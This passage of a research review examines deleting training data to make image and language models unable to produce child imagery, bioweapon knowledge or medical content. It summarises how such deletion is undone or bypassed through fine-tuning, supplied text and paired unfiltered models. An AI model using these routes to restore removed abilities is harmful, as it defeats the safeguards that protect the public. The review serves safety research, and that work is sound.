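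Creţu and colleagues tested deletion without other safeguards, and they call for research on how it works in combination with them. A commercial service would also check prompts and finished pictures, and if a user needed 12 attempts to succeed, it might notice after three.

### Fine-tuning after deletion

Someone who has a model's weights can also train it further. When Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the models recovered nearly all of the lost ability. Compared with their unfiltered versions, the CC3M model needed one more attempt and the LAION-Face model needed the same number. The people in the generated pictures looked younger than before fine-tuning, about 11 and 10 on average, but still older than those from the unfiltered models.

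The researchers also tried personalisation, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model one individual's likeness. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. This test was much smaller, with only five raters, all from the team.

The detector may be to blame for these results, since the filtered models' training data still included pictures of thousands of children. Creţu and colleagues therefore simulated a perfect deletion. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained before November 2022, and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared that month. The model's training data can't have included any pictures of Sprigatito, and its text encoder had not been trained on the name either.

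The researchers prompted the model with Sprigatito's name and 20 detailed descriptions, each five times, and never got a picture of the character. In earlier tests by He and colleagues, descriptions often produced famous characters, but those characters were in the training data. The Sprigatito test is a single example, but it suggests that a complete deletion can hold up against prompts.

Deleting the concept did not stop the model from learning it through fine-tuning. After training on 200 pictures from an internet search, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Since the name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", the researchers repeated the test with its letters scrambled, in case the name was helping the model. It succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

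The 200 pictures match the lower end of the imitation threshold, but the two numbers measure different things. Verma and colleagues counted pictures scattered among billions of others, while fine-tuning shows a model the same few pictures repeatedly.

A cartoon cat is also easy to learn, because Stable Diffusion could already draw cats, cartoons and glasses and had to learn only how this cat differs from others. Okawa and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning was generally not enough to teach their shape models a new ability. How easily fine-tuning can restore a deleted concept probably depends on how much related material the model has already learned. A general-purpose image model has learned a great deal of material related to characters and people.

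Creţu and colleagues conclude that deletion gives closed-weight models limited protection and open-weight models none. The claim about open-weight models is slightly too strong as a general rule, since a user still has to collect pictures and train the model on them. But it is fair for concepts whose pictures are easy to find on the internet, because this takes very little effort compared with training a new model.

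### Playgrounds, mothers and women

Deleting pictures of children also removes whatever else is in them. To look for side effects, Creţu and colleagues first computed CMMD on four collections of captions. This standard quality score compares a large set of generated pictures with real pictures for the same captions. The change after deletion was statistically significant in only two cases.

But an average over thousands of captions can hide damage to a few concepts. So the researchers chose three concepts that often appear with children ("playground", "mother" and "woman"), had each model draw each one 50 times, and asked raters about the images.

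The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model did not. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces at a playground mostly belong to children, so the detector probably deleted most playground pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, presumably including empty playgrounds.

Neither filtered model had more difficulty drawing women, and mothers became easier to draw. With fewer children in the pictures, "mother" may have become simpler to learn. But both filtered models drew older-looking mothers, and the LAION-Face model more often drew women and mothers in an artistic style, such as a painting. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

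Another model was trained on each dataset, using detectors with about half as many false alarms and slightly more misses, to test whether a more precise detector would cause fewer side effects.

| | Original detector | More precise detector |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M: child pictures caught | 93.9% | 91.6% |
| CC3M: other pictures flagged | 35.0% | 17.6% |
| CC3M: side effects | Older mothers | Fewer playgrounds; more artistic mothers |
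| LAION-Face: child pictures caught | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| LAION-Face: other pictures flagged | 18.1% | 7.8% |
| LAION-Face: changes to mothers and women | Older mothers; more artistic women and mothers | Neither the older mothers nor the more artistic women |

On LAION-Face, greater precision clearly helped. On CC3M, it removed some side effects but introduced others. Images of playgrounds got worse only with the more precise detector, even though it deleted fewer pictures, possibly because it used a language model to read the captions. A language model may infer from the word "playground" that a picture shows children, whereas a list of words for children doesn't contain that word. The difference could also be due to chance, because each result comes from a single trained model and the researchers made many comparisons.

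Larger datasets would have more images of playgrounds and similar subjects left after deletion, so Creţu and colleagues expect models trained on them to have less trouble drawing these subjects, but they don't expect the distortions to go away. If a detector deletes images of young mothers with their children more often than images of older mothers alone, the mothers in the remaining images will be older on average, regardless of the dataset's size.

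### Why deleting all people worked better

An earlier experiment at OpenAI worked much better. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (*GLIDE*, 2021) wanted to release an image model without helping people make deepfakes. They deleted the pictures that showed people from a collection of several hundred million internet images, and trained a small model on the rest. Testers then tried a set of prompts designed to defeat the filter, and none produced a recognisable human being.

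The researchers trained the detector, a classifier, on several thousand labelled pictures and set its threshold so that it missed fewer than 1% of the pictures with people in them. An early version missed some people in dim light or behind objects, but a more detailed image encoder fixed every such failure they had seen. They then ran the detector on 1,024 new pictures, checked the ones it labelled as having no people, and found no people in them.

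That check found no people in about 1,000 pictures, which is still compatible with people appearing in up to 0.3% of the training data, or about 300,000 of every 100 million pictures. GLIDE's training data may have contained more missed people than there were missed children in the filtered CC3M data. If so, the number of missed pictures alone can't explain why one deletion worked and the other did not.

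The results probably differ in part because a model can build a deleted concept from related ones that remain in its training data. Deleting a whole category therefore seems to work better than deleting part of one. Creţu and colleagues deleted images of children but kept images of adults, who also have faces, bodies and clothes. A model that can draw adults needs to learn only what makes a person look young. Nichol and colleagues deleted images of all people and of human-like objects, which left much less for a model to build a person from.

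The models and the tests differed too. The GLIDE model had only 300 million parameters, and a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data was better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. A larger model might have learned more from the few people the detector missed. The GLIDE testers looked for any success at all and reported no success rate, so they could have missed a rare success. They tested with prompts, so their result doesn't show what fine-tuning on pictures of people would do.

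Few companies could sell an image model that can't draw people. Creţu and colleagues point out that such a model would be much less general than any existing commercial or open one, so they tested a narrower deletion. GLIDE's filtered model was also worse at drawing an orange triangle and the recycling symbol, though nobody had tried to delete either. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset caused this. Stability AI later tried a narrower deletion too, removing sexual images from Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data but keeping images of people.

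The GLIDE team also tried to delete hate symbols, but trained its detector on only two that are common in America, the swastika and the Confederate flag. The team expected that symbols from elsewhere had stayed in the data. A detector for hate symbols covers only those its developers thought to include, whereas a detector for people can cover everyone in the world.

A user can also connect a filtered model to an unfiltered one. CLIP can steer a diffusion model by scoring how well each unfinished picture matches the prompt. When Nichol and colleagues paired their filtered model, GLIDE, with a public version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same version of CLIP worked about as well with another public image model, so releasing GLIDE added little to what users could already do.

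## Deleting hazardous knowledge from a language model's training data

Word lists missed many pictures of children because the captions didn't mention children. In text, a list searches the same words the model learns from, and one list of technical terms found about 98% of the documents it was meant to find.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used that list to test deletion in language models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data without documents related to biological weapons. They wanted to know whether a model with open weights would still lack this knowledge after someone tried to train it back in.

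### A list of 6,178 terms

To avoid working with dangerous material, O'Brien and colleagues used a proxy called WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Experts wrote the questions to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. WMDP-Bio's makers also collected 24,453 research papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

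A language model processed 15,231 of the hazardous papers, extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, and then checked each term again individually. The researchers removed terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A random sample of the list contains many virus names, but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells.

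The list flagged a document only if it contained at least two of these terms. This simple rule avoids much of the damage that a single stray word did in C4. If listed terms turned up in ordinary pages at random, with an average of λ per page, the chances of a false alarm would be

P(at least one) = 1 − *e*<sup>−λ</sup> and P(at least two) = 1 − (1 + λ)*e*<sup>−λ</sup>.

If listed terms appeared on average once every ten pages, a rule requiring at least one term would flag 9.5% of pages, and a rule requiring at least two would flag 0.5%. A virology paper uses dozens of the terms, so requiring two hardly affects whether it is detected.

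However, the list also flags much harmless general biology. On a test set made mostly of biology papers and rewritten versions of them, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. These figures imply that it also flagged about half of the harmless ones.

The keyword blacklist flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training data, or about 35 million. O'Brien and colleagues tried two ways of handling flagged documents. Their strong filter deleted all of them. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, which came from the web. For the last 50 billion, where half of the text was academic or instructional, a classifier reviewed each flagged document, and the researchers replaced the documents it rejected with ones it cleared. In that final phase, the strong filter deleted 9.36% of the documents and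 the weak filter deleted 4.96%.

Both filters deleted far more than the target. The classifier's threshold was 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a very low score was enough for deletion. The researchers also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5 in both phases, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine of the web documents that the strong filter deleted as more likely than not to be hazardous.

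### What the models still knew

A model can score well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% by chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and removed the 405 questions that all three got right. For a second version of the test, they left the options out of the prompt, measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

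| Test | No deletion | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

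With the options hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. The multiple-choice result is less impressive than it looks. What matters is the part of the score above chance, and the share of it that survives deletion is

(*a*<sub>filtered</sub> − 25) / (*a*<sub>unfiltered</sub> − 25),

where *a* is the score in per cent. This comes to 58% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one, so the models kept half or more of their advantage over guessing. Some of it may be exam technique that the screening missed, since the same models were close to chance when they could not compare the options.

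Filtering did little damage to scores on the general tests. The model trained on weakly filtered data has a higher average score than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, which tests how well a model finishes passages. That is not enough evidence to conclude that deleting biology improves this skill.

The effect on ordinary biology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the models to keep this knowledge, so they tested it separately with high-school and college biology questions, but their finding of no apparent net loss is about abilities outside biology. A list that flags half of general biology papers could easily do some harm to biology knowledge. The weak filter's replacement documents were meant to limit this harm by keeping the amount of science about the same. Two other experiments, one at Anthropic and one on medical text, suggest that losses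 appear first in neighbouring science.

### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimated the computation for one training run as

*C* = 8.32 × *P* × *D* = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.50 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The weak filter added 0.61% to this, and using the classifier in both phases would have added 0.83%. About half of the larger figure went on generating examples to train the classifier. Reading the flagged documents took only a quarter of one per cent of the training computation, because the list had already cleared more than nine documents in ten on ordinary processors.

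Filtering looks more demanding when measured in machine time. It took 80 graphics processors about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 needed to train a model. The share is this high presumably because string searches and a small classifier use such hardware inefficiently. It is still modest, and a developer only has to filter a dataset once to train many models on it.

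### Training the knowledge back in

For open-weight models, the important test is fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on the 24,453 hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared deletion with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. In earlier work, safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the fine-tuning throughout, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods.

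The two methods also responded differently to harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and deletion prevents it from forming.

The 10,000 steps are not a large obstacle in themselves, since they took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 300 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the model's earlier training data. That is far below Creţu and colleagues' standard for open-weight models, which is about the effort of training a new one. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, and they expect the data to be the real obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material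 may be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

The researchers also tried adding false documents about hazardous biology to the final training phase. They hoped that a model with false beliefs would be harder to teach the real facts than a model with no beliefs on the subject. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

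### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can still use hazardous information it never learned in training if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read a scientific text and find the answer in it.

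This matters more as models gain search tools, since a model that can look up a paper doesn't need to remember it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the paper too, so the model would add little. That argument holds for finding a single fact, but it is less persuasive if the hard part is understanding and combining many papers, which is the kind of help a novice would want from a capable model. Their questions did not test that ability.

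Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the supplied text contained the answer, so adding it to a filtered model gave protection that deletion alone did not. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can combine the two, which is the main reason to doubt that deletion alone can make an open-weight model safe.

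For a closed-weight model, the same weakness is useful because one filtered model could serve both vetted biologists and everyone else. The developer could give the biologists access to a database of hazardous papers and withhold it from other users.

### Anthropic's narrower filter

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic, with a smaller effect, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would again score 25%, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics,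 prose and code showed no significant drop.

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, which left little to remove. The choice of threshold also kept the result modest. Chen and colleagues could have made the filter stricter, but they found that too strict a filter mainly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology. They chose a setting that avoided this, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much.

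Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of finding hazardous documents. They scored most of them by F1, which combines precision *p* and detection rate *d* in one number:

F1 = 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, had the highest F1 score, 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94. When the researchers used both in sequence, however, the hazardous score rose slightly instead of falling. They had measured F1 on documents written by a language model, and real web pages may have been different enough to make the F1 scores misleading. Testing a filter this way is apparently a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data.

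Chen and colleagues also tried a word list, which scored each document by how densely the names of hazardous things occurred in it. Adding the list to their small classifier brought no consistent gain, probably because the classifier already caught most of those documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the list did most of the filtering and the classifier corrected the list's false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge their model had lost.

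### Deleting tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or remove a whole web page, even if the page is about indoor farming and mentions salmonella in only one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed only the targeted words and phrases. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the rest of biology. Their models were smaller, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

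The researchers filtered medical tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still receives the tokens as context, but the training software ignores how well it predicts them, so the model isn't trained directly to produce them. In removal, the software also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, which hides the content but leaves gaps in the sentence.

Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier to decide which tokens to remove. It looks at the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" means one thing in a medical article and another in a computer manual. It also had to learn to recognize whole phrases, because the verb in "insert a catheter" is as medical as the noun.

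In tests of 521-million-parameter models at many filtering thresholds, token filters reduced biology performance less than document filters did for the same loss of medical ability. In the largest models, token filtering still slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but it did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect on medicine as a slowdown in training. If a filtered model trained with computation *C* ends up predicting medical text with loss *L* (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token), the slowdown is

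*S* = *C* / *C*<sub>0</sub>(*L*),

where *C*<sub>0</sub>(*L*) is the computation that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, *S* was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. A model of 1.8 billion parameters thus predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. The number is probably less exact than it sounds. The models in the study span only a few hundredfold in computation, so the comparison seems to rely on extending the trend to models smaller than any they trained.

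The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On free-response health questions, another model judged the answers from models trained with token filtering to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were fluent but false, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. An unfiltered model learns much more medicine from additional training than a filtered one does, so the gap between them widens. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse at some size, because very capable models could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from material in the prompt.

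Missed tokens weaken deletion even in small models. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when the researchers added random errors to its decisions, even a small increase made deletion much less effective. A stricter threshold made up for a weak classifier, but the model lost more of its other knowledge and needed more training to recover it.

Their fine-tuning result is less encouraging than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how much medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model that had undergone unlearning needed the fewest tokens. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, those trained with loss masking 3 times and those trained with token removal 13 times. So deletion delayed relearning without preventing it, and deleting whole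 documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, was barely better than unlearning. The studies used different models, subjects and unlearning methods, and matching an unfiltered model's predictions is a different test from answering questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance* applies to deletion in general.

Token filtering unexpectedly made it easier to train a model to refuse only medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal declined about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that a model can easily tell tokens it was trained on from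 tokens it was not, which is all this task requires.

### A removable part instead of a deletion

Deletion from the training data is permanent, so a developer who wants one model for virologists and another for the public has to train both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. It presents an alternative, GRAM, which the research firm AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates only the virology group. The developer can later delete or keep each group, so one training run with four groups gives sixteen versions of the model.

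The experiments used ordinary filtering as the benchmark, so they also partly check the earlier results. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a group worked about as well as never training on the subject. The effect grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had also found. A small amount of fine-tuning easily undid unlearning, but GRAM and filtering both resisted it. These tests measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products, and it adds that some hazardous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either method to separate.

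Even the people who tested deletion disagree about how long it will keep working. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien warns companies against treating it as a robust solution for open-weight models, and expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". The measured trend is the opposite, but it covers models only up to 5 billion parameters. The experiments also did not examine the models he is worried about, which reason well over supplied text.

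*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's training text, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future versions.

### Why deletion looks better in text than in images

These results look much better than Creţu and colleagues' results for pictures of children, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Children in pictures | Hazardous biology | Medicine |
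|---|---|---|---|
| Unit deleted | Picture | Document | Token or document |
| Detector errors | Missed 6% to 13% of targets | Missed about 2% of targets | Mislabelled about 11% of tokens |
| Material for relearning | 1,000 pictures | 24,453 papers | Medical papers |
| After fine-tuning | Almost full recovery | Substantial resistance | Recovery, after a delay |
| Measure of failure | One successful picture in several attempts | Average score on fixed questions | Matching the unfiltered model's predictions |

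Better detection explains some of the difference. The text filter missed a smaller share of its targets, and Rathi and Radford showed by experiment that small increases in error make deletion much less effective, though their evidence covers only text. But missed targets can't explain the fine-tuning results, because Stable Diffusion quickly learned to draw Sprigatito, a character it had never seen.

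How the two studies measured success matters at least as much. Creţu and colleagues counted the attempts needed to get one good picture, while O'Brien and colleagues reported averages. Deletion also had a large average effect in the image study, so part of the difference between text and images comes from the scoring methods.

There is a good reason to score image and language models differently. A user can see at once whether a picture shows a child and discard the failures, but someone who asks for a fact they don't know can't tell the right answer from wrong ones, so asking again helps much less. A practical task may also need many facts at once. If it takes ten, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. At 60% per fact, it succeeds in 0.6%. This argument rests on arithmetic, and none of these studies tested it on a real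 task. The argument would also fail wherever users can easily check answers, for example by running code.

The amount of data needed for relearning also seems to differ greatly, from a thousand pictures in one experiment to more than 24,453 papers in another. The subjects differ in size, so these results don't establish that text is harder to relearn than pictures. A model learns the same thing from each of two hundred pictures of Sprigatito, but it learns little about one virus from a paper on another, so a model that has lost a whole field has to relearn thousands of separate facts.

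That suggests breadth matters more than the medium. The GLIDE experiment fits this idea, since deleting all people from an image model's data worked much better than deleting only children. So does the difference between the near-total loss of medical knowledge and the small reduction Anthropic got from a narrow filter. But these comparisons also involve differences in model size, detector quality and threshold. None of the studies varied breadth alone, so the idea is still a conjecture with some support.

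O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that deletion works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but fails for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They had some evidence for the second half, because models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning. They did not apply the idea to images, but it extends to them naturally. An image model can assemble a child's appearance from adults, drawings and proportions, and a slightly wrong face is still a face, whereas a slightly wrong gene sequence may be useless. This extension is untested, however, and large language models can infer some facts from others, so they may recover some of the precise knowledge that was deleted.

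The language models did worse in one respect, because they could use hazardous knowledge as soon as someone put it in the prompt, whereas twenty detailed descriptions of Sprigatito never produced an image of him. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, since an abstract contains the answer, while a verbal description leaves out most of what a character looks like. An uploaded reference picture would be closer to an abstract.

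A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is due more to the breadth of the deleted field or to the use of text instead of images. Researchers could take a language model trained before November 2022 and fine-tune it on a few hundred pages about Sprigatito. If it learned the character as quickly as the image model did, that would point to breadth as the larger factor.

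## What deletion does to quality and generalisation

The filters for pictures of children and for C4 both deleted a lot of harmless material. *Deep Ignorance* found no apparent loss of model quality outside biology, even though its filters also deleted far more than their target. The damage seems to depend less on how much a developer deletes than on what the model can still learn from the remaining data.

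### What else goes with the deleted pictures

Suppose a collection of a million pictures includes 20,000 of beaches. A filter for nudity deletes 5% of the whole collection but 40% of the beach pictures, because people on beaches wear little. The model now has 12,000 beach pictures to learn from. Their share of the collection also falls, from 2% to 1.26%, while the share of everything the filter left alone rises slightly. In general, if pictures of kind *k* make up a share *s*<sub>k</sub> of the collection, and the filter deletes a fraction *r*<sub>k</sub> of them and a fraction *r* of the whole, their new share is

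*s*<sub>k</sub>′ = *s*<sub>k</sub> (1 − *r*<sub>k</sub>) / (1 − *r*).

Reducing the number of pictures of a subject matters mainly when few remain. Stable Diffusion needed only a few hundred to learn a face or a style, so a model with 12,000 beach pictures left in its training data could probably still draw a beach. Reducing their share of the training data affects what the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify a subject. Asked for a holiday photo, it would draw a beach less often and a mountain more often.

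The remaining pictures may also differ from the deleted ones, as probably happened with the mothers and playgrounds in Creţu and colleagues' data. Deletion could even remove the only pictures of something unusual, such as a wheelchair on sand.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

The best-known complaint about a safety filter's side effects concerns Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 and trained on pictures from the LAION collection. LAION's detector scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the developers set the threshold for deletion at 0.1. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a model card for the next version, calls this setting conservative. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would have deleted a picture with an 85% chance of being harmless.

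Stability AI had a reason to be strict. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both would be disastrous. It chose to delete the pornography. Thorn recommended keeping the two apart because of the same worry that a model could combine them.

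Users then found it harder to get good pictures of people. About two weeks later, Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", though it gave no figure. It also said that the new dataset had greatly improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. We would expect this pattern if the detector mistook ordinary pictures of people for sexual ones, since it would be unlikely to make that mistake with a building.

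Stability AI made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further. The first 55,000 steps used the old threshold of 0.1, and another 155,000 used 0.98, which deletes only pictures that the detector scores as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI said that this reduced false alarms and improved anatomy and hands, and that the filter still removed adult content, but it published no measurements with these claims. The higher threshold probably let some sexual pictures back in, because a detector rarely gives such a high score to every picture it should catch. According to the model card for 2.1, faces and people may still come out badly.

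In version 2.0, Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed. Users could no longer get pictures "in the style of" Greg Rutkowski, an illustrator whose work they had often imitated, and celebrities had become harder to draw. Meyer reports that Mostaque told The Verge, a technology news site, that these changes came from how the tool encodes data and that the company had not filtered out artists.

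His explanation is plausible. The two encoders had learned from different captions, so an artist's name could have a distinctive embedding in one and a vague one in the other. Prompting with the name would then no longer produce the artist's style, even if the artist's pictures were still in the training data. For celebrities, the filter may also have contributed, because it removed so many pictures of people.

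Version 2.1 offers a partial test because it kept the new encoder, so the encoder can't explain why images of people improved from 2.0 to 2.1. The looser filter probably does, but 2.1 also had 210,000 more steps of training. Comparing 2.1 with the model after the first 55,000 of those steps, which still used the strict filter, would help separate the two effects, but Stability AI's announcement doesn't include that comparison. The company did report that many old prompts worked again in 2.1 and that it drew pop culture well, which suggests that the encoder wasn't the only cause of those losses in 2.0 either.

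### Women in DALL·E 2's training pictures

OpenAI ran a cleaner experiment on the filters for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (June 2022) describes classifiers that deleted violent and sexual images from a collection of several hundred million. OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images because it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters deleted roughly 5% of the collection, and most of the deleted images did not violate OpenAI's policy.

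The company then trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

Caption counts suggested that the filters were the cause, because filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original dataset may have shown women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

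These numbers seem too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have dropped from 50% of the combined total to

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) = 47.8%.

Perhaps the filters deleted some kinds of pictures of women far more often than others, or perhaps the model exaggerates small imbalances in its data. OpenAI gives no counts for the "ceo" pictures, so the effect may also have been smaller than it looked.

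OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. In its toy example, a filter deletes half of the cat pictures and three-quarters of the dog pictures from a collection that had equal numbers of each, leaving two cats for every dog. If the training software counts every error on a dog picture twice, the model learns as if the numbers were equal.

A real collection has too many categories for anyone to list them and set each weight by hand. So OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal numbers from each. The image's weight is then

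*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images that resemble many of the deleted ones get high weights.

This classifier has to be fairly weak. If the filter kept a share *k* of the collection, each image it kept is 1/*k* times as common in the filtered collection as in the original, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight, *k*, and correct nothing. A weaker classifier can recognise only broad types, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to the types that lost the most images.

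After weighting, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% each. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts where the bias had appeared. But weighting only makes the remaining images count for more, so it can't replace what is missing if a filter has deleted every picture of, say, female swimmers.

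For its next model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This increased the amount of training data and reduced the bias against drawing women, though the document doesn't say by how much. The deletion was less thorough, and an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content, so OpenAI also relied on checks on prompts and finished pictures.

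### Rare examples

Weighting can help when a filter leaves too few examples, but it can't replace an only example that the filter deleted. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much such examples matter. They studied image classifiers, so their numbers may not apply to models that produce images or text.

They first defined memorisation. For a training photo *i*,

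mem(*i*) = P(model labels *i* correctly, trained with *i*) − P(model labels *i* correctly, trained without *i*).

A typical photo of a bee scores close to 0 because the model can recognise it from the other bee photos, while a very odd one scores close to 1 because the model gets it right only if it was trained on that photo. The influence of a training photo on a test photo is how much more likely the model is to label the test photo correctly when the training photo is included than when it is left out.

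Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the 50,000 small training photos in CIFAR-100, which are sorted into 100 categories. For any photo, about 2,800 models had trained on it and 1,200 had not, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Leaving out one photo at a time would have required millions of training runs.

They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photo raised the chance of labelling a particular test photo correctly by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. They then trained new models without those training photos, which made up at most about 2% of the collection.

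| Test photos | Accuracy with all training photos | Accuracy without the influential ones |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 that depended on influential photos | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The overall loss of 2.54 points looks modest. Nearly all of it comes from the 888 dependent photos, which account for

0.0888 × (72.14 − 45.38) = 2.38 points.

Accuracy hardly changed on nine-tenths of the test. For 774 of the remaining 888 images, only one training photo had a strong influence, so there was nothing similar to take its place once it was deleted.

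Feldman and Zhang deliberately removed the most influential photos. A safety filter chooses photos by subject, so it would probably do less damage of this kind. Some of the pairs were near-copies or photos from the same series, which makes the dependence less surprising. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence scores, and most of those showed different scenes that looked alike.

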